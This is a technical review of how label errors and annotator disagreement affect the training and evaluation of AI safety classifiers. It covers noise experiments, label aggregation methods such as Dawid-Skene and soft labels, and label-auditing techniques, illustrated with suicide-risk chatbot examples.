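*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports the most direct recent test on a safety classifier. Na trained small models on 127,465 examples to judge whether requests and replies are harmful and whether a reply is a refusal, then repeated the training with a share of the labels flipped at random. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) used the same base model, ModernBERT-large, but trained it on 2,818 synthetic messages for tasks such as sorting support requests and rating urgency. Khan and Misri also tested harsher noise, which changed each affected label to the wrong option that correctly trained models were most likely to choose. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* flipped the labels of positive and negative reviews.

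| Experiment | Model size | Noise | Score with clean labels | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na, encoder | 395 million | Random, 10 / 20 / 30% | F1 83.0 | 82.2 / 81.5 / 80.6 |
| Na, T5 | 220 million | Random, 10 / 20 / 30% | F1 80.0 | 78.7 / 77.0 / 75.4 |
| Khan and Misri | 395 million | Random, 10 / 20 / 40% | Accuracy 86.9 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 78.1 |
| Khan and Misri | 395 million | Most tempting wrong option, 20% | Accuracy 86.9 | 79.4 |
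| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, GPT-2 | 124 million | Random, 20 / 30 / 40% | Accuracy 91.3 | 90.7 / 88.8 / 75.5 |
| The same, Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | Random, 20 / 30 / 40% | Accuracy 94.4 | 90.7 / 81.6 / 57.7 |
| The same, Llama 2 | 7 billion | Random, 20 / 30 / 40% | Accuracy 94.1 | 91.6 / 95.1 / 85.1 |

Random label noise of 10% did little harm in both experiments that tested it. In Khan and Misri's single run, the loss was too small to detect, although their interval includes losses of up to 1.7 points. Differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance, because most conditions had only one run. Llama 2 even scored higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none flipped.

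The amount of data seems to explain part of the robustness. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the F1 of Na's encoder by 1.5 points. It lowered the accuracy of Khan and Misri's model by 3.4 points with all its training data and by 5.6 with half. The tasks and measures differ, but averaging over similar messages would produce this pattern. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the majority label of three similar messages is wrong about 10% of the time, and that of eleven about 1%.

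The steep losses in the review experiment when 40% of labels were flipped also fit the formula. With two categories and flips at that rate, q = 0.2p + 0.4, so every ideal score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A small error in learning can then put a message on the wrong side of 0.5.

When 20% of the labels were wrong, choosing the most tempting wrong option did more than twice as much damage as choosing a wrong option at random. Khan and Misri estimate that 2,818 examples with random errors were worth about 1,100 clean ones, while the same number with tempting errors were worth about 460. Tempting errors are both concentrated on one option and plausible, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two properties.

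Noise also changed the models' confidence. Khan and Misri's model was on average 6.6 points more confident than accurate when trained on clean labels, and 12.3 points less confident than accurate when trained on labels with 20% random errors. Some of this may come from the training program, which adjusted the model's confidence on examples that contained the same errors. A threshold chosen for a model trained on one set of labels may not suit a model trained on another.

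Confusion between two risk categories can be less serious. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, simulated 37% label noise between two types of reasoning failure in medical question answering. A three-type classifier lost 2.9 points, but a separate decision that treated the two confused types as one was unaffected. By the same logic, if annotators confused self-harm with harm to others, the decision to flag a message would be unaffected, but the chatbot might give the wrong kind of help.

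### Do random flips resemble expert error?

The flips do not depend on the text at all, though Na describes them as realistic label noise. An annotator who made errors like these would mislabel an explicit suicide threat as often as a veiled one. Khan and Misri say that their results are not evidence about human labels, because human errors depend on the item.

Their check with a second language model supports this. It disagreed with the reference labels on 37 of 1,065 test items, and the fine-tuned classifier was wrong on 40% of those, compared with 12% of the rest. The disagreements also tended towards the most tempting wrong option. The second labeller was not a human expert, but the result shows that errors are concentrated in hard items, where good examples matter most for training a risk classifier.

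Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the effect of real human errors using Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not, keeping one label per comment. A 250-million-parameter model reached 84.7% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning on these labels, compared with about 96% with correct labels. This gap of more than 11 points is a severe case, because the researchers deliberately combined the 150 least reliable workers with the 150 most reliable.

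None of these experiments added errors modelled on the ones clinicians make, so Na's small losses are probably an optimistic estimate for a classifier trained on expert labels with the same error rate. Na also added no label errors when training the models that write out their reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether written reasoning protects against wrong labels.

### Wrong labels in the test set

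Errors in test labels distort only the classifier's score. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy A, a share e of the test labels is wrong, there are two categories and the errors are independent. The classifier's answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

Measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

If a classifier's true accuracy A is 0.95 and the label error rate e is 0.10, its measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The classifier errs on 5% of items but appears to err on 14%, and most of those apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Wrong labels also multiply the difference between two classifiers' accuracies by 1 − 2e, so true accuracies of 95% and 90% would be measured as 86% and 82%. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) uses the same factor in an audit of safety tests and warns that label errors that depend on the classifier's score could enlarge a difference.

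High accuracy can hide the problem when risk is rare. If we test a perfect classifier on the 10,000 noisy labels from the example, it flags the 100 people at risk, 90 of whom are labelled "at risk", so its measured precision is 90%. But the test set contains 189 "at risk" labels, so its measured recall is only 48%, while its measured accuracy is 98.9%. Lowering the threshold to raise this recall would make the classifier worse.

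Developers of safety classifiers now often attribute poor scores to wrong labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a classifier from the company Astroware AI, describes a review of 1,420 apparent failures on public test sets. The reviewers judged the test label wrong in 51.5% of cases, including 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. The prompts labelled harmful in the test sets included "Write a plan for world domination". Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

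Some of these labels are clearly wrong, but the new miss rate is less certain than the examples suggest, because the company judged the labels by its own policy, which may differ from the test sets' policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) looked for the opposite mistake, content that a test set had wrongly labeled acceptable, and changed labels only when three human auditors agreed with its system. It reports changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, which the HaloGuard review also covered. Both audits found many label errors of the kind that had lowered their own systems' scores.

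Reviewing only failures also misses items where the classifier and the label give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, this overstates accuracy only slightly. In the example with 95% true accuracy, correcting every wrong label among the failures gives 95.5%. The overstatement can be much larger if the classifier and the labels share errors. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), a suicide-prevention expert reviewed 300 labels from records of violent deaths and found problems in 38% of the cases where a Llama model disagreed with the human annotators and 13% of those where it agreed.

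## Training on several judgments of the same item

When several experts label the same message, the team has to turn their labels into a training target, the value that the loss compares with the classifier's output. Suppose annotators A, B and C label a message to the invented support chatbot, and only A marks it "at risk". The team has five main options for the target.

| Method | Training target | What the classifier learns to predict |
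|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "safe" | The label that most annotators would choose |
| Adjudication | "safe" or "at risk", depending on the discussion | The adjudicators' decision |
| Votes weighted by reliability | 0.28, with the error rates used below | The probability that the message is risky |
| Share of votes | 0.33 | The share of annotators who would flag the message |
| Separate predictions | A: "at risk"; B and C: "safe" | Each annotator's own label |

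The targets 0.28 and 0.33 are both soft labels, meaning numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a single category, but they measure different things.

### Majority vote and adjudication

Majority vote removes scattered mistakes, because two of three annotators rarely make the same mistake by chance. But it exaggerates agreement. If 30% of clinicians would flag a certain kind of message, a majority of three clinicians would flag it only 22% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost never would. A classifier trained on the large panel's majority labels would learn to treat such messages the same as harmless ones.

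Adjudication works better than voting when one annotator has noticed something the others missed, because that annotator can point it out in discussion. The result is still a single category, so the classifier does not learn how close the decision was.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) examined both practices in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow rated the same 60 patient records on a five-level scale from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). The researchers trained one classifier on each consultant's labels and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from another dataset. Half of these records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Agreement between pairs of classifiers averaged a kappa of 0.255, so the classifier's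 decisions would have depended heavily on which consultant a hospital chose to label the records.

A classifier trained on the majority label of all eleven consultants had an F1 of 0.254. When the researchers limited the vote to consultants whose own classifiers reproduced their labels with an F1 above 0.7, the majority-label classifier's F1 rose to 0.438. They recommend checking whether each expert's labels are learnable before combining them. This check can catch an inconsistent expert, but an expert who consistently applies a bad rule would pass it. Even the classifiers trained on two of the consultants with the most learnable labels agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.27.

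The study was small and its scoring was strict. Only an A counted as correct for a patient who left alive and only an E for one who died, although a consultant could reasonably give either patient a middle rating. In a second test with five hours of data per patient and more lenient cut-offs, limiting the vote helped only slightly.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also conclude that there may be no "super expert" whose labels should settle disputes. They did not know which consultants were senior, so they compared how well each classifier reproduced its consultant's labels with how well it did on the new records, and found a correlation of 0.51. How well a classifier can learn a consultant's labels is a poor substitute for the consultant's seniority, so this is weak evidence against adjudication by a senior clinician.

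### Weighting votes by reliability

If a team knows how often each annotator errs, it can use their labels to calculate the probability that a message is risky. Suppose that 10% of messages are risky. Annotator A catches 90% of the risky messages and clears 95% of the safe ones. Annotators B and C each catch 60% and clear 90%. Suppose also that the annotators' errors are independent given the message's true category.

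When only A flags a message, there are two possible explanations:

- The message is risky, A caught it, and B and C both missed it: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144.
- The message is safe, A wrongly flagged it, and B and C both cleared it: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.03645.

The probability of risk is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or 0.0144 / 0.05085 = 0.28. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

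| Who flags the message | Majority vote | Share of votes | Probability of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | safe | 0 | 0.002 |
| Only B | safe | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Only A | safe | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| B and C | at risk | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| A and B | at risk | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| All three | at risk | 1 | 0.99 |

Majority vote gives opposite labels to messages that only A flags and messages that only B and C flag, although their probabilities are almost equal. The share of votes is the same whether only A or only B flags a message, although A's flag is much stronger evidence. A weighted vote of this kind is the best possible rule if the annotators' errors are independent, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

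### Estimating reliability without correct answers

A team that has correct labels for enough messages can count each annotator's errors. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, as an approximation for teams that have no correct labels. The model estimates the true categories and the annotators' error rates together, alternating between using the error rates to estimate the categories and using the categories to estimate the error rates.

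The procedure needs a first guess, such as the majority vote. In 10,000 messages that exactly match the rates in the example, the majority flags 963. B flags 73% of these, which is the first estimate of B's catch rate. This estimate is too high because B's own vote helped decide the majority.

The program estimates the categories by putting the current error rates into the calculation above, which gives a probability of risk for every message. In the first round, a message that only A flags gets a probability of 0.12.

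**Estimate the error rates.** The program then recalculates each annotator's rates, counting a message with a probability of 0.12 as 12% of a risky message. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the general formula. For B's catch rate, with pᵢ as the current probability for message i, it becomes:

B's catch rate = (sum of pᵢ over the messages B flagged) / (sum of pᵢ over all messages)

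B's estimate falls to 67% after this round and 65% after the next. Further rounds bring it closer to the true 60%, and the probability for messages that only A flags rises towards 0.28.

This works because independent errors leave a pattern in how often each combination of votes occurs. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that three informative annotators are enough if their errors are independent, though the procedure can stop before it reaches the best solution. Having trusted labels for some items makes a good starting point more likely. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of labelled videos, fixed the categories of those items and set each annotator's initial error rates from their mistakes on them. It also set the model to trust its in-house experts from the start. A clinical project that did this would be assuming its experts are reliable, which is part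 of what it wants to measure.

Dawid-Skene can be much more accurate than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three annotators per item whose error rates differed between categories. Majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. A simpler weighted vote, which did not estimate separate error rates for each category, did no better than majority vote. Simulations probably favour Dawid-Skene, since real annotators often share habits.

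### When annotators share mistakes

Suppose that B and C trained at the same clinic and always give the same label, but individual error rates are unchanged. C's label then adds no information to B's. The true probability of risk is 0.47 when only A flags a message and 0.07 when only B and C flag it. The calculation that assumes independence counts B and C's shared opinion twice, so it still gives 0.28 and 0.30.

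The result is worse if the program also has to estimate the error rates. When two annotators always agree, the Dawid-Skene model fits the labels best if it assumes both are always right, so it would treat their shared label as the truth. A, the best of the three, would appear to catch only 39% of risky messages, and the estimated base rate would rise from 10% to 15%.

Adding more annotators does not necessarily help. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that methods for combining votes that assume judges err independently can keep making errors however many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance. Language models are especially likely to share mistakes because they have similar training data and designs. Their alternative method also estimates how pairs of judges tend to vote together. With six language models as judges, it outperformed the older methods on three tasks, including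 toxicity.

Annotators can also make the same errors because a message is hard, for example when they all tend to miss indirect hints. GLAD, an extension of Dawid-Skene, gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, and models the probability of a correct label as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). This helps when some annotators get the hard items right, but not when all of them make the same mistake.

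### Training on the share of votes

The ordinary cross-entropy loss needs only one change to accept a soft label. The share h of annotators who flagged the message replaces the label y:

L = −[ h log q + (1 − h) log(1 − q) ]

The loss is lowest when the classifier's output q equals h, and its derivative with respect to the raw score is q − h. If 70% of clinicians flag the message about the dog and q starts at 0.15, the derivative is −0.55, so training raises the score, but less strongly than with the label "at risk", which gives −0.85. If q later overshoots to 0.95, training on the soft label lowers it again. Training on each clinician's label as a separate example gives the same average loss.

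Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether soft labels teach a model anything that majority labels don't. The data were 3,113 sentence pairs, and for each pair 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. Accuracy against the majority label was similar, at 77.8% with soft labels and 76.9% with majority labels. But soft labels raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. Label smoothing, which makes every target less certain by the same amount, did not raise this correlation.

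Kohli then varied the number of raters, including on a version of the DICES chatbot-safety data with 990 conversations. Labels from three raters gave 90% of the possible improvement in matching the share of raters who chose each label, but only 62% of the possible improvement in recognising disputed conversations. With ten raters, the figures were 96% and 83%. Three psychologists per message may therefore be enough to estimate roughly how many would flag it, but too few to show reliably which messages are contested.

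Small panels also make soft labels hard to test. In *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*, Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters to estimate whether all, most, few or none of three annotators would find a term hateful in its sentence. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. With this training, the average F1 over the four answers rose only from 0.308 to 0.311 for a model that had already had preference training, and fell from 0.271 to 0.240 for one that had not.

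The first result is a negligible gain of 0.003, though the researchers describe it as an improvement. Part of the difficulty is that the target varies by chance. If two thirds of people would call a term hateful, exactly two members of a three-person panel will do so only 44% of the time, so even a perfect model would often miss the exact count. The scoring also counted every wrong answer equally, although "most" is closer to "all" than "none" is.

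Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got a clearer result from preference training in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained models to write less toxic replies, so the study is only indirectly relevant to classifiers. They used 5,475 toxicity ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, covering 1,761 prompts and replies.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
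|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per item | 0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The number of examples could also explain some of the differences, since raters disagreed about 85% of the items, which left few unanimous ones. It is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority vote, since both reduce an item's ratings to one value. An average on a five-point scale preserves moderate views that a majority vote can discard.

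### The share of experts and the probability of risk

A soft label of 0.5 can mean that half of the experts would flag the person, which is different from a 50% probability that the person is at risk. Suppose two psychologists both estimate a 20% chance of danger, but one flags anyone above 10% and the other flags anyone above 30%. The soft label is then 0.5, because it depends on how much risk each psychologist tolerates as well as on their estimates of the risk.

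The distinction is important for choosing a threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability of risk, with no cost for correct decisions. Flagging a message has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not flagging it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which gives:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A message that only A flags has a probability of 0.28, which is well above the threshold even though the majority called the message safe.

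Of 10,000 messages labeled by the original, independent annotators, 1,000 are risky. Majority vote misses 208 of them and wrongly flags 171 safe messages. Counting each miss as nine false flags gives a weighted error of 9 × 208 + 171 = 2,043. A threshold of 0.1 on the probability of risk misses only 64 risky messages and wrongly flags about 536 safe ones, for a weighted error of about 1,112.

The threshold applies to the probability of risk, so applying it to the share of votes flags too many people. On average, A, B and C catch 70% of risky messages and flag 8.3% of safe ones. If these rates hold for every kind of message, the formula for class-dependent noise gives an expected vote share of 0.083 + 0.617p, where p is the probability of risk. A threshold of 0.1 on this share flags everyone with a probability above 0.027, about a quarter of the intended level. The correct threshold on the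 share is 0.145.

A team can account for the consequences of errors more easily in the threshold than in the labels. If the classifier outputs probabilities, the team can show a helpline banner at 0.1 and use a higher threshold for contacting a relative, where a false alarm does more harm. If annotators have already allowed for one of these consequences in their labels, the team cannot easily separate the annotators' judgment of the danger from their judgment of the consequences.

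The Dawid-Skene model estimates the probability that a message belongs to the category that best explains the annotators' votes, so even this probability is not a forecast of what will happen to someone.

### Predicting each annotator separately

All the methods so far combine the votes before training, which removes the record of who disagreed. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (2024), Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that safety labels contradicted one another and that existing ways of combining them did not remove the contradictions. Combining labels also erased differences between groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender. Yang and colleagues suggest using measures from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to show how a method disadvantages minorities.

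A classifier can instead predict each annotator's label, leaving the team to combine the predictions later. For the message about the dog, it might output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for three psychologists. The team can average these numbers, weight them by reliability, or drop a psychologist whose labels turn out to be careless, without relabelling anything.

Jury learning lets a moderator choose explicitly whose judgment counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 annotators. The model predicts an annotator's rating from the comment's text and the annotator's identity, groups and past ratings. A moderator specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws a jury of matching annotators from the dataset and averages their predicted ratings, then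 outputs the median of these averages.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that makes the same prediction for every annotator. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so information about individuals improved the predictions more than group membership did. The average error fell especially far for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

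Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, which changed 14% of the classifications. The share of non-White members on their juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers should choose openly whose views a classifier reflects. The 14% figure measures how much that choice matters, but not whether the new classifications were better. The method also needs a large pool of annotators, because with only three psychologists, every jury would have the same three members.

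*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition in which fifteen teams worked on datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, and the other was to predict each annotator's own label. The three best systems overall on the first task all predicted individual labels and then combined them. One of them, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels and used it to predict new ones.

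The competition results are encouraging for per-annotator models but do not show that they are necessary. On the irony dataset, a system that used no information about annotators tied for first place in predicting the share of annotators who chose each label. Individual labels in that dataset were also hard to predict. The winning system got 28.9% of them wrong, while always giving the most frequent answer would get 31.6% wrong.

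The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped much more than age, gender or other demographic details. A project with a few psychologists could collect such examples easily. But every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues could not measure how well the systems predict a new annotator's labels. None of the four datasets concerned safety.

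## Checking labels before they are used for training

Weighted votes and soft labels limit the harm from wrong labels, but a project can also find and correct many of these labels before training starts. It can first check the annotators, then check samples of their work, and finally decide what to do with each disputed item. All of these checks work worst on rare risky messages that look safe.

### Testing the annotators

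In a qualification test, a new annotator labels items whose answers the team already trusts. Suppose the test has 20 items and the pass mark is 18. An annotator who is right 95% of the time has a 92% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time still has a 21% chance.

The choice of test items matters as much as their number. At a base rate of 1%, 20 random messages usually contain no risky one, so an annotator who marks everything "safe" would pass. A test for the invented support chatbot should therefore include indirect hints, like the message about finding a home for the dog, and metaphors like "I'm drowning in work". *CourtGuard* reports label errors that suggest other useful items. Annotators of one public dataset missed violations in requests framed as a professional's work, such as a journalist's article. Annotators of another dataset marked harmless replies as unsafe because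 the topic was sensitive.

Annotators who pass the test may later tire or drift from the policy. To detect this, a team can mix hidden test items with known answers into the ordinary queue. If one item in 20 is a test item, an annotator who labels 1,000 items answers 50 test items. If 45 of those answers are correct, the annotator's estimated accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. That is precise enough to detect a collapse in quality but not to rank two good annotators. Teams also tend to pick test items with obvious answers, so the results overstate accuracy on difficult messages. If several experts miss the same test item, the team's answer may be wrong.

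Overlapping annotation, in which two or more people label the same items, doesn't require items with known answers. It reveals disagreement but not shared mistakes, and every extra label costs money. To save money, a team can start with full overlap and later assign most items to one annotator, keeping a small overlap to check whether the annotators begin to disagree more.

### Auditing a random sample

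An audit estimates the error rate of the finished labels. Someone who did not produce them relabels a random sample without seeing the original labels, and the team investigates every difference. If a share e of all labels is wrong, the probability that n random items contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 items, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or just under 5%. If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For n items without an error, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such items.

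When an audit finds errors, the team can calculate an interval for the error rate. *Peerify* (2026), a test set for checking claims in peer reviews, compared automated labels with human consensus on 300 claims, and 271 matched. If those claims are a random sample, the 95% interval for the mismatch rate is about 7% to 14%.

A low overall error rate can hide a serious failure on rare risks. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, annotators caught 90 people at risk and labelled 9,811 messages "safe". Suppose an auditor checks 300 of the "safe" labels and finds no errors. Up to 1% of all the "safe" labels, or about 97 messages, could still be missed risks. If 97 were missed, the annotators would have missed more than half of the people at risk. False flags are much easier to measure, because the auditor can check all 189 "at risk" labels.

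### Confident learning

An audit finds only the errors in its sample. Automatic methods instead search the whole dataset for labels that a trained model rejects. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that needs only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities:

1. Divide the data into parts (four in the researchers' experiments). Train a model on all parts except one and have it predict the labels of the remaining part. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it, since a model can memorise a wrong label.
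2. For each category, take the items with that label and average the probability that the models give to the category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. Find each item's likely label, which is the category whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, choose the most probable. Count the items in a table of given against likely labels, leaving out those that reach no threshold.
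4. Scale each row of the table to the number of items with that given label. The cells where the two labels differ now estimate the number of errors.
5. Rank the items for review by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other. The lowest margins come first.

Suppose annotators have labelled ten messages.

| Given label | Predicted probability of "at risk" | Threshold for the given label |
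|---|---|---|
| At risk | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Safe | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.80 |

The threshold for "safe" is 0.80, the average of the probabilities of "safe" in the second row (0.98, 0.97 and so on). "I'm drowning in work", which an annotator flagged by mistake, has the 0.10 in the first row. Its probability of "safe" is 0.90, which is above the threshold, so its likely label is "safe". The message about the dog has the 0.70 in the second row, which is above the "at risk" threshold of 0.65, so its likely label is "at risk". "I was suicidal in my twenties" has the 0.30 and reaches neither threshold, so it is left out of the table.

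| Given label | Likely "at risk" | Likely "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 3 | 1 |
| Safe | 1 | 4 |

Scaling the second row from five items to six gives an estimate of 1.2 errors among the "safe" labels. The message about work is first on the review list, with a margin of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The message about the dog is second, with a margin of −0.40.

Setting a separate threshold for each category is useful when a category is rare, because models often give rare categories low probabilities. If messages labelled "at risk" have an average predicted probability of only 0.30 for that category, a message labelled "safe" with an "at risk" probability of 0.35 is worth rechecking, but a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would miss it.

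Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error under certain conditions, mainly that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. The example of the 10,000 messages shows how much this condition matters. Both earlier versions have 10 missed risks and 99 false flags. Suppose the model learns exactly what share of each kind of message the annotators flagged.

| | Errors spread evenly within each category | Errors concentrated in hints and metaphors |
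|---|---|---|
| Threshold for "at risk" | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Threshold for "safe" | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Missed risks found | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False flags found | 99 of 99 | 0 of 99 |

Wrong labels stand out when the errors are spread evenly, because the model scores every risky message 0.90 and every safe one 0.01. If the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of message, the model learns the annotators' pattern of errors. It then scores indirect hints 0.17 and alarming metaphors 0.25. Neither score reaches either threshold, so none of the errors appear in the table.

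The ranked list is partly useful because the 99 false flags are near the top. But the first two items are the only indirect hints of danger that the annotators labelled correctly, so a team that automatically deleted the top of the list would lose them. The ten hints that the annotators missed come after 402 other messages.

A real model may do better because it can recognise a hint from what it learned before fine-tuning. However, the method's strongest results come from images with artificial noise that depended on the category. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a set of small images, did not match the errors people recognised.

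### Following a label through training

Neural networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, and methods based on training dynamics use this to check labels. After each pass through the data, the team records the probability that the model assigns to each item's label.

| Message, labelled "at risk" | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit threat | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
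| A complaint about homework | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A home for the dog | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The model gives the wrong label on the homework complaint a high probability only at the end of training, when it has begun to memorise its training data. The label on the message about the dog is correct but hard to learn, so its probability is also low at first and then fluctuates. Some methods use both the average probability and how much it fluctuates to separate hard items from mislabelled ones. Others average the margin, or track the loss, as *Loss Knows Best* (2026) does to find errors in video labels.

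When classifiers have low confidence in a label, that is a good reason to check it but a poor reason to delete it, because the label may still be correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had since relabelled. All 66 disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images. Among those with a clear new annotation, 61% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Selecting the same number of images by lowest average confidence in the original label worked about as well, with 58% of the labels wrong.

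However, by Guo's formula, only about a fifth of all the wrong labels are among those that all 66 models rejected. Of these rejected labels, 39% were correct, and deleting them would remove difficult examples that a classifier needs. These results come from photographs, where most labelling errors concern what is visible, so the proportions may differ for messages about suicide.

### Language models as error detectors

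A language model can judge labels without training on the dataset, so it does not learn the annotators' habits from it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked four models, each with four prompts, whether one text was factually consistent with another. They averaged the probabilities and compared the result with the original labels for 160 items from each of four datasets. Two experts who co-wrote the paper relabelled the items where the two disagreed, without seeing either answer.

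The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. The published rates imply 182 disputed items, and the experts sided with the models on 84 of them, or 46%. Disputed labels were more likely to be wrong when the models were more confident. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Reviewing only high-confidence disagreements therefore saves experts' time but leaves more errors uncorrected.

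Nahum and colleagues also tested whether automatic cleaning improves training. They either reversed labels that conflicted with the models' confident predictions or removed those items, then averaged the results of five training runs. Performance rose by up to 4%, while the same changes to random items brought no such gain. When model confidence was high, reversing labels worked better than removing items, perhaps because it kept the training set larger. These datasets had many errors to correct, so a carefully labelled set may benefit less.

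Comparing flagged labels with random ones also shows how much a detector improves on chance. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimated how strongly each training example pushed a model towards preferring longer replies. Four people then reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones without knowing the original choices. They judged 47 of the suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of the random ones.

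Detectors can also miss most errors. In Guo's audit of ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, a person who labelled a sample without seeing the original labels found about 10% of those labels wrong. Two models that could read images found only 4.0% wrong.

Some projects let a model's answer replace the original label. For *Protect* (2025), a set of safety classifiers for businesses, a teacher model changed about 21% of the labels, mostly from "failed" to "passed". *Protect* describes these changes as corrections, but changing a label from "failed" to "passed" could hide a real risk, so it would be worth having an expert check a random sample of the changes.

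### Adjudicating flagged labels

The last check is to decide what to do with each flagged item. Adding reviewers does not help if they share a bias. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. After three approvals, a calculation that assumes the reviewers are independent raises the probability to 98%. If a shared bias makes them approve 90% of wrong labels too, the approvals carry no information and the probability stays at 70%.

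Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods assuming reviews are independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when the reviews share a bias. Their alternative jointly tracks two explanations for the approvals, a correct label and a shared bias. When more approvals cannot distinguish between the two, it can request a new label or send the item to an arbitrator. In simulations where bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of reviews and errors by 4.65% on average, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The gain is small, but asking for a new label instead of another approval takes little extra effort.

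In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) combined model votes with expert verification to check training labels for Ant Group's safety classifier of the same name. They started with 1,918,565 examples from existing safety datasets. The language model GLM-5.1 labelled each example, and its label determined how the example was handled next.

| GLM-5.1's answer | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Matches the original label | Keep the example without further review |
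| Differs, and three further runs all support the change | Send to experts; keep if they confirm, delete if they reject |
| Differs, and the three runs are split | Relabel as "borderline" |

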